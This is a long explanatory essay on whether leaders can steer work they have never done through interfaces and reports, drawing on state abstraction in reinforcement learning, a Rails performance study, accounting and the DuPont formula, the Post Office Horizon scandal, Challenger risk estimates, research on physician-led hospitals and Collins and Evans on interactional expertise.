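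### Knowing what to do and knowing what it is worth

A manager usually makes a series of decisions, each of which affects the next. Researchers study this case in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. Their standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which an action earns a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A state abstraction sorts states into groups and treats all states in a group as the same. The group the program receives as input corresponds to z in the formula.

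Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, organised earlier work into five types of abstraction. They differ in what states must have in common before the program may treat them as the same. From strictest to loosest, the states must share

1. the same immediate rewards and the same chances of reaching each group next,
2. the same value for every action, whatever policy (rule for choosing actions) the program follows afterwards,
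3. the same value for every action if the program acts as well as possible afterwards,
4. the same best action, with the same value, or
5. the same best action.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that any abstraction that meets one of these conditions also meets all the looser ones below it. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, restates the main results. The best plan a program finds using any of the first four types of abstraction is also the best plan for the full problem. If the states in a group share only their best action, the program may end up with a worse plan.

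An interface can be perfect for carrying out today's decision and still be useless for choosing what to aim at next. Suppose a factory has two machines that should both run normally, one earning 6 a day and the other 1. An interface that shows only the right setting causes the operator no loss, because the loss formula gives zero when the states behind each report share a best action. But the manager has to decide which machine to keep when the factory closes a line next month, and the interface doesn't show her what each machine is worth.

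These conditions are strict. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that in some environments no two situations are exactly alike, so an exact abstraction can't simplify anything. The paper studies abstractions that group nearly identical situations and shows that the resulting loss has a limit. A goal-setter will almost always have to settle for an approximate abstraction of this kind.

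### Managers in a maze

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton designed a program that has to find a goal in a maze, and its upper levels are in much the same position as a goal-setter. The top level treats the maze as a single square, and each level below divides every square into four. Each square has a "manager", a small learning program that can order a move north, south, east or west at its own scale, or a search within the current square. Only the lowest level moves through the maze.

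A manager has only as much detail about the position as its orders require, and no information about how lower levels carried them out. It does need information about when a task is done and what it took to complete. Lower levels earn rewards for carrying out an order even if the order was a mistake, and earn nothing for disobeying, even if they reach the goal that way. Managers update their estimates only from orders that every lower level carried out faithfully.

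On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, this program was slower at first than an ordinary one with a single level, and then learned much faster. The same thing happened when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They did little to tune the programs, so the exact speeds don't mean much. Still, the result modestly supports the counterargument, since the upper managers learned to set useful tasks without making any moves themselves. They could do this because they had plenty of practice and accurate reports of successes and penalties.

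The coarse view did have a drawback. In one square the program went north when south would have been better, because of the way the levels divided the maze. Dayan and Hinton were more concerned that what happens next can depend on details too fine for a manager to observe, which can make the problem insoluble. Suppose a wall runs down the middle of a large square. An order to go east works from one side of the wall and fails from the other, but the manager can't distinguish the two. More practice at giving orders won't fix this. Dayan and Hinton suggested adding two other researchers' method for detecting such cases and dividing the troublesome squares more finely, which amounts to changing the interface.

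### New goals and old interfaces

The maze program still worked when the goal moved, because the task was still to reach a location and the lower levels could already navigate the maze. A different kind of goal can be much harder.

In the factory example, the manager might spend years deciding only whether to run the machine normally or switch it off. Wear doesn't affect that decision, so her interface's designers sensibly left it out, and the loss is zero. Then a customer offers a bonus for a rush order, and she considers pushing the machine for the first time. Relying on the same interface now loses her 3.2 a day. Nothing on her screen has changed, and her years of good decisions are no evidence that it shows enough for this one.

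Designers can only plan for the decisions they foresee. Kiczales quotes a 1980 paper by Mary Shaw and Bill Wulf, who complained that the designers and implementors of programming languages based their decisions only on "notions of typical use" and made them too soon. Walsh and colleagues faced a similar problem when they tried to carry abstractions over from old tasks to new ones. Their method keeps any detail that mattered in at least one of a sample of earlier tasks. This works if the sample is large, but they acknowledge that if the sample is small or the new task is rare, the method may drop a detail that the new task needs.

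The interface is most dependable for routine goals, which need the least judgement. This is a problem for the counterargument, because choosing new goals is the job goal-setters are supposed to keep. Someone who had run the machines might well ask about wear before accepting the rush order, but so might someone who had read the maintenance budget.

Training in a trade doesn't always protect people from what their models leave out, either. Kiczales showed his audience a film of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in the wind in November 1940. Engineers knew that the movement of such structures had mattered in the past, but had decided they could ignore it.

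### Causes, and what the user can see

It helps to sort leaks by cause and by whether the user can see that something is wrong. Several of the software examples below come from Spolsky.

| Cause | The user can see it | The user can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and cost | Saving a file takes far longer on a remote server | A query is fast on test data but will become slow as the data grow |
| Component failure | Someone cuts the cable and no email arrives | A file server is down when an email comes in, so the email is never forwarded |
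| Unusual inputs | C++ refuses to join two pieces of quoted text with a plus sign | A number exceeds its limit and, because of undefined behaviour in C, no warning appears |
| Omitted facts that a decision needs | The builder phones about soft clay | The manager's report leaves out wear |

If a leak is visible, the user can stop and get help, even if she doesn't know how to fix it. Execution experience may save her time, but so would a good technician. The leaks in the right-hand column are harder to handle, because she has to suspect a problem before she can ask anyone about it.

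The lost email shows how hard that can be. Some organisations keep their users' files on a shared server, and one of those files may contain a user's forwarding instructions. If the server is down when a message arrives, the mail program can't find the instructions and doesn't forward the message. The shared server and the forwarding system are both good abstractions, but combining them causes the problem. To foresee it, the user would have to know that her forwarding instructions are stored on another machine.

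Layers made of people can also leak because somebody misreports on purpose, which cables and file servers don't do.

### Slow pages in twelve web applications

Anecdotes like these can't show how much harm leaks do in ordinary work. Junwen Yang (not the Yang who tested compilers), Subramaniam and colleagues measured one kind of leak in *How not to structure your database-backed web applications* (2018). They studied web applications built with Ruby on Rails, which lets programmers handle database records as if they were ordinary objects. Rails writes the SQL queries itself, so programmers may not know which queries their code will produce.

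The researchers took the two most popular open-source applications in each of six categories, such as forums and online shops. They filled the databases with made-up records modelled on public statistics and had an automated browser visit the pages. With 20,000 records in the main table, fewer than these applications usually hold in real use, 11 of the 12 had pages that took more than two seconds to load. They picked out 40 operations that were slow or slowed down disproportionately as the data grew, and found 64 problems in them. They also examined 140 problems developers had already fixed. The 204 problems fell into nine recurring patterns, and about half of the problems were misuses of Rails commands.

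Rails has two commands, "any?" and "exists?", that can both check whether a shop sells any product whose stock it doesn't track. They give the same answer, but "any?" may make the database go through every product and count the matches, while "exists?" stops at the first match. Replacing "any?" with "exists?" made an operation in one application 1.7 times faster on the server. In another application, a page fetched 50 records and then sent a separate query for the story attached to each one. Combining the 51 queries cut the page's loading time from 1.10 seconds to 0.34.

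The researchers fixed all 64 problems. The median fix made the server's work twice as fast, and more than 78% of the fixes took fewer than five lines of code. Across 39 of the problem operations, the average loading time fell from 4.17 seconds to 0.69. Some of the gains required giving up functionality, including the largest speedup, about 39 times, which came from removing a check on whether to show users some guidelines.

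These results support Spolsky. The developers were experienced enough in Ruby to build popular applications, but Yang and colleagues think choosing the right command takes deep expertise in how Rails and the database work. Testing before release often misses such problems because they may appear only with large amounts of data. As with the rush order, a detail that was safe to ignore at first began to matter when circumstances changed.

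The study doesn't show how often Rails leaks, because the researchers looked for slow pages and didn't count all the commands that worked well. It also covers only speed, not silently wrong results. The synthetic data may not match real use, although developers responded about 14 of the 64 problems and confirmed all 14.

The researchers then wrote a simple program to search the code for nine wasteful patterns. It found 428 cases, only three of which were among the 64 problems they had already fixed. By the time of publication, developers had confirmed 53 of the 428 and rejected none. Somebody had to understand the database to write the program, but a developer who runs it can replace a wasteful command without understanding why it is slow. A tool can therefore save people some learning time when mistakes are simple enough to find by matching patterns. The researchers had also found many kinds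 of misuse that this kind of search would miss.

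## How far can executives steer by accounts and reports?

Executives are the other standard example of people who direct work they can't do. An executive may be responsible for thousands of people whose jobs she has never done, and she sees most of their work only as figures in reports. Accounts are the oldest and most standardised of these reports.

### How accounts compress a company

Bookkeepers record every transaction twice. If a bus company pays £200,000 for a bus, the bookkeeper adds £200,000 to vehicles and subtracts £200,000 from cash. If the company borrows the money, she adds £200,000 to vehicles and £200,000 to debts. In both cases, what the company owns still equals what it owes plus the owners' stake:

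assets = liabilities + equity

If a bookkeeper forgets half of a double entry, the two sides of the accounts will differ and she will know to look for a mistake. But the accounts will still balance if nobody records a fare, or if she enters a repair bill as a new vehicle, so she gets no warning of those errors.

Accountants then group the entries under common rules, so that readers can compare one company with another. For example, if they expect the bus to last ten years, they might count £20,000 of its price as a cost each year, even though the company paid the full price at the start. They summarise the results in an income statement (the profit for a period), a balance sheet (what the company owns and owes on one day) and a cash-flow statement. Finally, outside auditors check a sample of the entries against evidence such as invoices and bank records, and give an opinion on whether the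 statements are fair.

Accounts summarize a year's work by thousands of people in a few pages, which are enough for many decisions. A bank can use them to judge whether a bus company will repay a loan, and the owners can use them to decide how much money to take out, without knowing how to drive a bus.

### The DuPont formula

The American company DuPont showed how much an executive could do with such figures. In 1903 it began combining many separate explosives businesses, and its executives had to decide which plants deserved money to expand. Comparing profits would have favoured big plants, so they compared return on investment, the profit as a share of the money tied up in a plant. About ten years later Donaldson Brown, who had joined the company as a salesman, split this return into two parts:

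profit / investment = (profit / sales) × (sales / investment)

Suppose two plants both earn a 12% annual return on investment. The first keeps 12% of its sales as profit and sells as much in a year as the company has invested in it. The second keeps only 3% but sells four times the investment. An executive might ask the first plant's manager about idle equipment and unsold stock, and the second plant's manager about costs and prices. She can break the figures down further, such as costs into wages and materials, until she finds something specific to ask about.

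DuPont later bought a large share of General Motors, and Brown took his method there in 1921. The method helped a small head office oversee divisions that made several kinds of car. This supports the counterargument, since nobody could have had experience of all the work these two companies did.

But the people reading the figures had industrial experience. Pierre du Pont, who ran DuPont's finances and later the whole company, had trained as a chemist and worked in the family's gunpowder mills. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors from 1923, had spent years running a company that made bearings for cars. Sloan also looked beyond the reports. In *My Years with General Motors* (1964), he recalls visiting dealers in 1924 and seeing rows of unsold cars in St. Louis, Kansas City and Los Angeles. He cut production, and the company began collecting dealers' sales figures every ten days.

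### Two bus companies with the same profit

Two bus companies, North and South, each take £10 million a year in fares and make a profit of £1 million on an investment of £10 million. DuPont's formula gives both the same return on investment, made up of the same profit margin and asset turnover.

North spends £1 million a year on maintenance and £8 million on everything else. South is less efficient and spends £8.6 million on everything else. Its buses also need £1 million of maintenance, but paying for all of it would leave a profit of only £400,000. Its manager therefore spends £400,000 on maintenance and postpones the rest.

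He does the same in the second year, when South's buses begin to break down more often, though not often enough to lose it any fares. In the third year, breakdowns cost South £500,000 in fares, and it has to pay for the usual maintenance, £1.2 million of postponed work and another £300,000 because emergency repairs are expensive. It loses £1.6 million that year. Over the three years it earns £400,000, but it would have earned £1.2 million with proper maintenance.

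| Figure | What it shows | When |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue inspections | A growing backlog at South | Within weeks |
| Breakdowns per 100,000 miles | South getting worse than North | During the second year |
| Maintenance spending | South spending £600,000 less than North | End of the first year, if reported separately |
| Cash flow | No warning, because postponing repairs also saves cash | Third year |
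| Profit and return on investment | A large loss at South | End of the third year |

Comparing profit with cash doesn't help here, though investors often do it to catch tricks such as recording a sale too early. The balance sheet doesn't help either, because international accounting rules don't let South record a liability for repairs it hasn't yet done on its own buses. The maintenance figure comes earlier but is ambiguous, since South might have newer buses.

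The two best warnings come from the workshop. Mechanics would notice the backlog immediately, but an executive who had never repaired a bus could also understand it if someone reported it. Whether she needs to know about it depends on what she is deciding, as with the worn machine. Someone who wants to buy the company needs to know about the backlog, while a supplier whose bill is due next month can ignore it.

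### When people can change what the figures report

South's manager may have postponed the repairs because head office judges him by profit. People who know which figures their boss looks at can change their work to improve those figures, whether or not the work gets better. Compilers don't have this problem. If a programmer starts counting how often her program multiplies two numbers, the processor won't multiply less often as a result.

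For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives about how they decide what earnings to report, and interviewed another 20 in depth. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth, though most would accept only a small sacrifice. The working-paper version adds that 55% would avoid starting a very profitable project if it meant missing analysts' earnings forecast for that quarter. Four in five said they would cut discretionary spending, which included maintenance, to meet an earnings target.

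The executives preferred such actions to using the choices that accounting rules allow. This makes things harder for people who read the accounts, because an auditor can challenge a doubtful estimate, but leaving a bus unrepaired is a business decision, and the accounts record its cost correctly.

The executives were answering hypothetical questions, and they had some reason to play down how much they would sacrifice. In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), the same researchers claim that companies destroy more value by trying to hit earnings targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the time. That is hard to check, because companies don't report the projects they never started.

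Outright misrepresentation seems to be less common. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 169 chief financial officers of public companies. They estimated that about 20% of firms manage their earnings to give a false picture, and thought outsiders would find this hard to spot. So most accounts are probably usable most of the time, but a reader can't easily tell which ones aren't.

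### Relevance Lost and better measures

Accounts can also mislead executives when nobody is trying to influence them. H. Thomas Johnson and Robert Kaplan argued in *Relevance Lost* (1987) that American companies had developed nearly all their management accounting methods by 1925, and then let outside reporting shape the figures their own managers used. By the 1980s, they wrote, managers were getting information that was "too late, too aggregated, and too distorted" to plan with.

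Suppose a factory makes 9,000 ordinary locks and 1,000 special ones a year, and each lock takes an hour of labour. The usual method divides the factory's £900,000 of overheads, such as supervision and machine set-up, by hours of labour, which gives £90 per lock. But suppose the overheads really come from resetting the machines, which the factory does 10 times for ordinary locks and 90 times for small batches of special ones. Each reset then costs £9,000, so the overhead is £10 for an ordinary lock and £810 for a special one.

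If a special lock sells for £300 more than its labour and materials cost, the old method shows a profit of £210 on each lock and the new one shows a loss of £510. An executive relying on the old figures would try to sell more of these locks. An auditor would have no reason to object, since the company's total cost is the same under both methods.

The main reply to *Relevance Lost* is that better measures can repair the accounts, and Kaplan did much to develop this reply. He and Robin Cooper promoted activity-based costing, which traces overheads to the work that causes them, as in the lock factory. In 1992 he and David Norton proposed the balanced scorecard, which adds figures on customers, internal processes and learning to the financial ones. A scorecard for South could include overdue inspections.

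This reply is convincing for the locks but less so for South, because a manager whose bonus depends on the number of overdue inspections can order shorter inspections. Somebody also has to know that resets or inspections matter before anyone can design the measure. Johnson, unlike his co-author, argued in *Relevance Regained* (1992) that companies should stop using accounting figures to control operations and instead let workers improve the process directly.

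### The Post Office and Horizon

Britain's state-owned Post Office trusted one set of figures so much that it prosecuted people who disputed them. Subpostmasters run its local branches under contract. From 2000 they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu ran. Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have at the end of each four- or five-week period. If the branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible.

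A shortfall can mean that money is missing or that the record is wrong. After more than 500 subpostmasters sued, Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's computer system, had caused false shortfalls many times. One subpostmaster, Mr Latif, moved £2,000 from one terminal to another and it disappeared from the system. The Post Office argued that this couldn't have happened if he had followed the right steps, although it had trusted him to train other subpostmasters. Fraser's appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists 29 entries dated from 1999 to 2018. Several had no effect on branch accounts, but others caused problems for years, and Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to them.

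Managers had several reasons to blame the subpostmasters, one of which was a mistake about probability. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a Horizon bug. Even if that had been true, managers needed to know how likely a bug was once a shortfall had appeared. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts, a bug creates a false shortfall in five of them, and a thief causes a real one in another five. Horizon's accounts are correct for 99.95% of branches, but half of the shortfalls are false. Fraser treated Horizon's overall reliability and the cause of the shortfalls as separate issues, and rejected the Post Office's position on both for the years before 2017.

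Managers also relied on summaries. In October 2012, management data showed that the subpostmaster at Lepton had cancelled a customer's £76.09 phone-bill payment. He paid the Post Office the money but denied cancelling anything, and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer checked the audit data, the detailed record of what happens at the counter, and found that the subpostmaster had not cancelled the payment. Fraser thought it was common sense to consult this record in a serious dispute. But Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request above a yearly allowance, and there were signs that this discouraged the Post Office from asking for the data.

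Fujitsu staff, one layer down, knew more. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem had existed for years and affected a number of branches most weeks. Staff sometimes ruled out user error in their notes, then closed the case under a misleading code. They also debated whether to tell the Post Office or subpostmasters about faults. In an earlier judgment in the *Post Office Group Litigation*, the court found that one supposed investigation had consisted only of Fujitsu asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit".

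The Post Office's executives can't blame Fujitsu for everything. In July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a point-by-point report on a blogger's claims about Horizon. Later that day, the manager who had passed on her request told staff to stop work on it. Fraser never learned why. That month, the Post Office's board heard that its computer systems were not fit for purpose, while its solicitors were telling the subpostmasters that the evidence pointed to human error or dishonesty. Vennells didn't need experience of the work to ask a good question, but she lacked an organisation that would answer it.

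Subpostmasters and their families suffered most of the harm. Sir Wyn Williams, the public inquiry's chair, concluded in the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, that senior employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). He saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal. About 1,000 people were prosecuted and only 50 to 60 avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*. Some 236 went to prison, and thousands wrongly lost their contracts or were suspended.

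Correction has taken more than two decades. The High Court judgment came 19 years after Horizon's introduction, and legal fees took most of the £58 million settlement. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by law in 2024. By the end of September 2026 the compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The inquiry still hasn't assigned responsibility. Williams said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* in July 2026 that the inquiry's other five volumes would appear together and were "still some months away". Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police are focusing on 15 suspects but don't expect to have their files ready for prosecutors before late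 2027.

### Two estimates of the Space Shuttle's safety

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

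NASA's management put the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers at its Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300.

Feynman also described how officials treated evidence of a fault as evidence of safety. On earlier flights, hot gas had eaten into the rubber seals of the booster rockets, in one case a third of the way through. Officials called this a safety factor of three. But the seals were not designed to erode at all, so Feynman thought the damage showed that something was wrong. He suggested that managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding, or might sincerely have believed their own claims because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

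Which goals are sensible depends heavily on which estimate is right. NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year, or 240 over ten years. If the risk on each flight is 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing at least one shuttle over those ten years is about 0.2%. If it is 1 in 100, the chance is about 91%. Managers who believed the first figure could reasonably plan a busy timetable and invite a schoolteacher aboard. Feynman thought the effort to keep to the timetable was in turn weakening safety standards. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1 in 68, which is far closer to the engineers' estimate.

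Technical experience didn't always prevent bad decisions. Robert Lund, who ran engineering at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters, at first recommended against launching in the cold. He changed his mind after a superior told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

### Audit, independent channels and complaints

An audit lets executives check a summary against the evidence behind it. The auditor needs to be independent of the people being judged, and somebody has to act on her findings. In 2011, the accounting firm Ernst & Young warned that some users of the Post Office's management data could change reports without documented approval, but the Post Office kept relying on this data in disputes. An audit also covers only what the auditor sets out to check, so South's auditors could confirm every figure in its accounts without inspecting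 any of its buses.

Independent channels help because the people reporting through them don't have to please the manager whose work they describe. Sloan's tour of the dealers was one such channel. Feynman found another in NASA's software work, where a separate group tested programs as a sceptical customer would. He praised this group and criticised management suggestions to cut back on expensive testing. The Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012 but dropped them in 2015. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* recounts that the mediation scheme that followed their investigation also collapsed. An executive can set up an independent channel without knowing the trade, but it won't help her if she can close it when she dislikes the results.

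Complaints take less effort to gather and come from people who have already noticed something wrong. Each subpostmaster saw only one branch and could easily believe the mistake was his own. Head office could have compared thousands of branches and noticed the same problem in many of them.

Apparent carelessness can also turn out to be a fault in the system. The Post Office used transaction corrections to adjust branch accounts after it found a discrepancy. In 2007, corrections for the National Lottery totalled about £22.8 million. Lottery terminals ran on a separate system that did not transfer sales to Horizon automatically. The Post Office automated the transfer in 2012, and the total fell below £1 million. It had already fallen to £4.5 million the year before, so automation may not explain the whole drop, but Fraser concluded that the change had remedied a deficiency in Horizon and had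 nothing to do with careless subpostmasters.

In many years the Post Office issued more than 100,000 transaction corrections of all kinds. An executive who had never worked behind a counter could still ask how many subpostmasters disputed them and turned out to be right, but the figures needed to answer that question don't exist for most of the years Horizon has been in use.

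## Must a leader have done the work?

Pierre du Pont and Alfred Sloan both had years of industrial experience before they used figures to run large companies, so their success can't show whether they needed that experience. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing leaders who once did their organisation's main work with leaders who never did. Hospitals suit this comparison because doctors run some of them and professional managers run the rest.

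### Doctors who run hospitals

For *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), the management researcher Amanda Goodall traced the careers of 300 chief executives who ran the top 100 US hospitals in each of three fields (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care), as ranked by US News & World Report in 2009. Doctors ran 51 of the cancer hospitals, 33 of which were in the top half of the list. They also ran 37 of the heart hospitals and 34 of the digestive ones. In all three fields, hospitals run by doctors had higher quality scores, by eight or nine points or about 25%, and the difference was statistically significant.

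Goodall, in *Should Doctors Run Hospitals?*, adds that doctors led only 235 of the country's 6,500 hospitals, so they were far more common among the leading hospitals than elsewhere. But she warns that this doesn't prove doctors lead better. Her data cover only one year, and the best hospitals may prefer to hire doctors. She still finds the pattern interesting, because the top hospitals have the money and prestige to attract almost anyone and tend to choose doctors.

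That preference alone could produce a gap like the one she found. Suppose that only money matters, so that a rich hospital scores 40 and a poor one 20, whoever runs it. There are 50 of each. Doctors run 33 of the rich hospitals and 18 of the poor ones, the same split as between the two halves of Goodall's cancer list. The hospitals run by doctors then average about 33 points and the others about 27, a gap of more than 20%, even though the chief executives have no effect on the scores.

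Two larger studies found almost no benefit from having a leader who had done the work. *Do Hospitals Led by Physician CEOS Have Better Leapfrog Scores?* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,926 US hospitals on their Leapfrog safety grades, which run from A to F and come out twice a year. Doctors ran 139 of these hospitals. After adjustment for size and region, they did no better than the rest: 34% of them earned an A both times, against 38% of the others. With so few doctors in the sample, the study could have missed a small benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

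*Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2022) used data from 2019 and added patients' ratings. Patients were slightly more willing to recommend hospitals run by doctors, but the correlation was only 0.08, so the chief executive's background would account for less than 1% of the variation. After allowing for differences such as size, ownership and teaching status, the researchers found no significant link between having a doctor in charge and either safety or patients' ratings.

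These results don't flatly contradict Goodall's. She compared leading hospitals on how well they treat difficult illnesses, while Leapfrog grades a much wider range of hospitals on safety. A doctor in charge might help a hospital attract the best cancer surgeons without reducing infections. Still, if medical experience greatly improved a chief executive's decisions in general, it would probably have made some difference to safety too.

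### Doctors on the board

Reviews of the research are more favourable to doctors. *Clinical leadership and hospital performance* (Sarto and Veronesi, 2016) reviewed 19 quantitative studies of clinicians in hospital leadership, most of which reported benefits. A few reported worse results, mainly financial ones. But 84% of the studies, like Goodall's, looked at a single point in time, so they can't show whether clinical leadership caused the results.

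Only about a fifth of the studies looked at chief executives, while 60% looked at boards of directors. This matters because, in a study of English hospitals that Veronesi worked on, care was better where clinicians were more involved in the board, but the chief executive's background made no significant difference.

If that is right, it supports the counterargument. An organisation may need people near the top who have done the work, but the person in charge need not be one of them. It also means comparisons between leaders can't show what happens when nobody has experience. A professional manager who runs a hospital may never have practised medicine, but she can ask the medical director and hundreds of doctors, so she isn't directing the work through an interface alone.

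*Do health-care institutions perform better under leaders with medical or non-medical backgrounds?* (Mohmad, Lee and Bakit, 2024) reviewed eight studies that directly compared the two kinds of leader. Four found better performance under doctors, one found better performance under managers, one found no difference and two had mixed results. The study with better results for managers, from the Arab world, ranked hospitals by their web presence, including how many pages their sites had and how many other sites linked to them, which is a weak indicator of how well a hospital was run. Counting the eight results as votes would be a mistake, because every study looked at a single point in time and the review didn't assess their quality.

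### Basketball coaches, racing teams and supervisors

Success is easier to measure in sport. Goodall, Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald studied basketball coaches who had been players. The better they had been as players, the more games their teams won years later.

Goodall and Ganna Pogrebna then looked at six decades of Formula 1 motor racing. The most successful team leaders were more likely to have started out as drivers or mechanics than as managers or engineers with degrees, and this pattern came from the former drivers. A leader's decade of competitive racing raised the chance of a podium finish by about one in seven. Goodall and Pogrebna controlled for the team, the circuit, the year and the number of cars, which makes it less likely that the result arose because strong teams hired famous drivers.

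But engineers do some of a racing team's most important work. If having done the work were enough, they should have made good leaders too. Perhaps driving teaches something about racing that engineering doesn't, or drivers and sponsors are more willing to listen to a former driver.

Supervisors are a different case, because they work with the same few people every day. Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2017) used data on 35,000 employees in Britain and the United States. According to a summary by City, University of London, which promotes Goodall's research, the best predictor of employees' job satisfaction was their immediate supervisor's competence. The researchers measured competence partly by whether the supervisor could do the employee's job. They also used employees' ratings of their supervisor, and people who like their jobs may well rate generously.

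More recently, Bäker, Goodall and colleagues, in *How clinical expertise drives job satisfaction in Danish hospitals*, surveyed 184 clinical directors and 803 doctors who worked under them. Directors with more clinical expertise managed their staff better, and their staff were more satisfied and more inclined to stay. The effects were small, with coefficients of 0.03. The study compares clinical directors with more and less expertise, so it can't show how someone with no clinical experience would have done.

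Job satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a leader chooses good goals. A head of surgery might be fair, understanding and popular but still build a new wing that the hospital doesn't need. Goodall suggests that expert leaders might help in several ways, including by making better decisions, having more credibility with staff, attracting talented people and creating a better working environment. The last three would matter much less to someone directing AI agents, because agents don't resign over poor leadership.

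City's summary also describes research on 30 years of Danish company records. Companies earned the highest return on their assets under chief executives with decades of experience in the same industry, rather than under accountants or generalists from other sectors. Return on assets comes closer to measuring whether a leader sets good goals. But someone can spend decades in shipping without ever working on a ship. Such a person has both domain expertise and years of contact with people who do the work, and the Danish figures don't separate the effects of the two.

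### How to settle the question

Goodall points out that researchers can't assign chief executives to hospitals at random, and calls for studies that follow hospitals over time. If selection panels score their candidates, researchers could compare hospitals where a doctor narrowly beat a professional manager with hospitals where a doctor narrowly lost to one. With enough cases, the two groups should be much alike except for who got the job, so researchers could reasonably attribute later differences to the appointment.

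Researchers would also have to measure the quality of the leaders' goals. For example, they could check whether new wards filled up, whether projects came in near budget, and how quickly leaders abandoned failing plans. A hospital's death rate would be a poor measure of those goals because it depends on the work of too many other people.

Even this would compare doctors with non-doctors, who differ in much more than practice. A trial with new managers could separate the effect of practice from those other differences. Researchers would randomly assign some managers to do the work for six months, some to spend that time talking with people who do it, and some to study well-designed reports. All of them would then choose among real past projects whose outcomes the researchers already know.

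If the managers who only read reports chose as well as the others, that would support the counterargument. If talking worked as well as doing, and both worked better than reading, then leaders would need practitioners around them but would not need to have done the work themselves. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have argued for two decades that talking can work that well.

### Learning to talk like a physicist

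A surgeon who runs a hospital has probably never worked as a pharmacist, radiographer or nurse, so she must understand most of the work she directs without having done it. Collins and Evans call the ability to do a field's work contributory expertise. They distinguish it from interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language and judgements, gained by talking with practitioners rather than by practising.

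Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that specialists couldn't work together without interactional expertise. He spent more than 40 years among gravitational-wave physicists. Each of them learns one or two specialities, such as hanging mirrors or analysing data, and coordinates with the others by talking. An outsider who joins in the talk without learning a speciality is therefore not much worse off than a newcomer who learns just one. Collins thinks interactional expertise is also the main expertise of people who manage large scientific projects.

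*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) gives an example of how far it can go. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. Collins claimed the team needed to do more research on noise, the unwanted disturbances that can hide a signal. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the required level, and that arms a hundred times longer would provide the remaining sensitivity.

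Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the machine. It hadn't, but the big detectors would need to, because it takes more light to fill longer arms. They would run in a way the team had not fully explored. Barish agreed that this could introduce new noise, but he considered it a matter of boring, hard work, not a fundamental obstacle.

Collins had never built any part of a detector, yet he asked the kind of question about feasibility that a goal-setter ought to ask. He had help, because he based his case on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist. Asking a good question also doesn't guarantee a good decision. LIGO's detectors later reached the sensitivity that Barish had promised, so Barish was right to think that his team could deal with the noise.

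### The imitation game

Collins and Evans test interactional expertise with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A judge who belongs to some group sends written questions to two hidden people. One also belongs to the group and answers honestly, while the other pretends to belong. If judges can't tell them apart, the pretender has probably learned to understand the group's way of life.

Collins took the test himself. A gravitational-wave physicist sent the same seven technical questions to him and to another physicist. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven said they couldn't tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

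The test was easier than it sounds. Collins and Evans say that mathematical questions were not allowed and that they edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. The test also involved only one pretender, who had an unusual amount of preparation, so evidence about ordinary people has to come from larger groups.

In one such experiment, published in 2006, Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and Hall recruited colour-blind people and people with normal colour vision. They predicted that colour-blind people would be better at passing as colour-perceivers than people with normal vision would be at passing as colour-blind, because colour-blind people spend their lives hearing others talk about colour, while most people with normal vision rarely hear about colour-blindness. The results matched the prediction, and judges with normal vision did no better than chance at picking out the colour-blind pretenders.

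Colour-blind judges could catch pretenders with normal vision by asking about traffic lights, because many pretenders assumed that colour-blind people read the lights by their position, which the judges knew was wrong.

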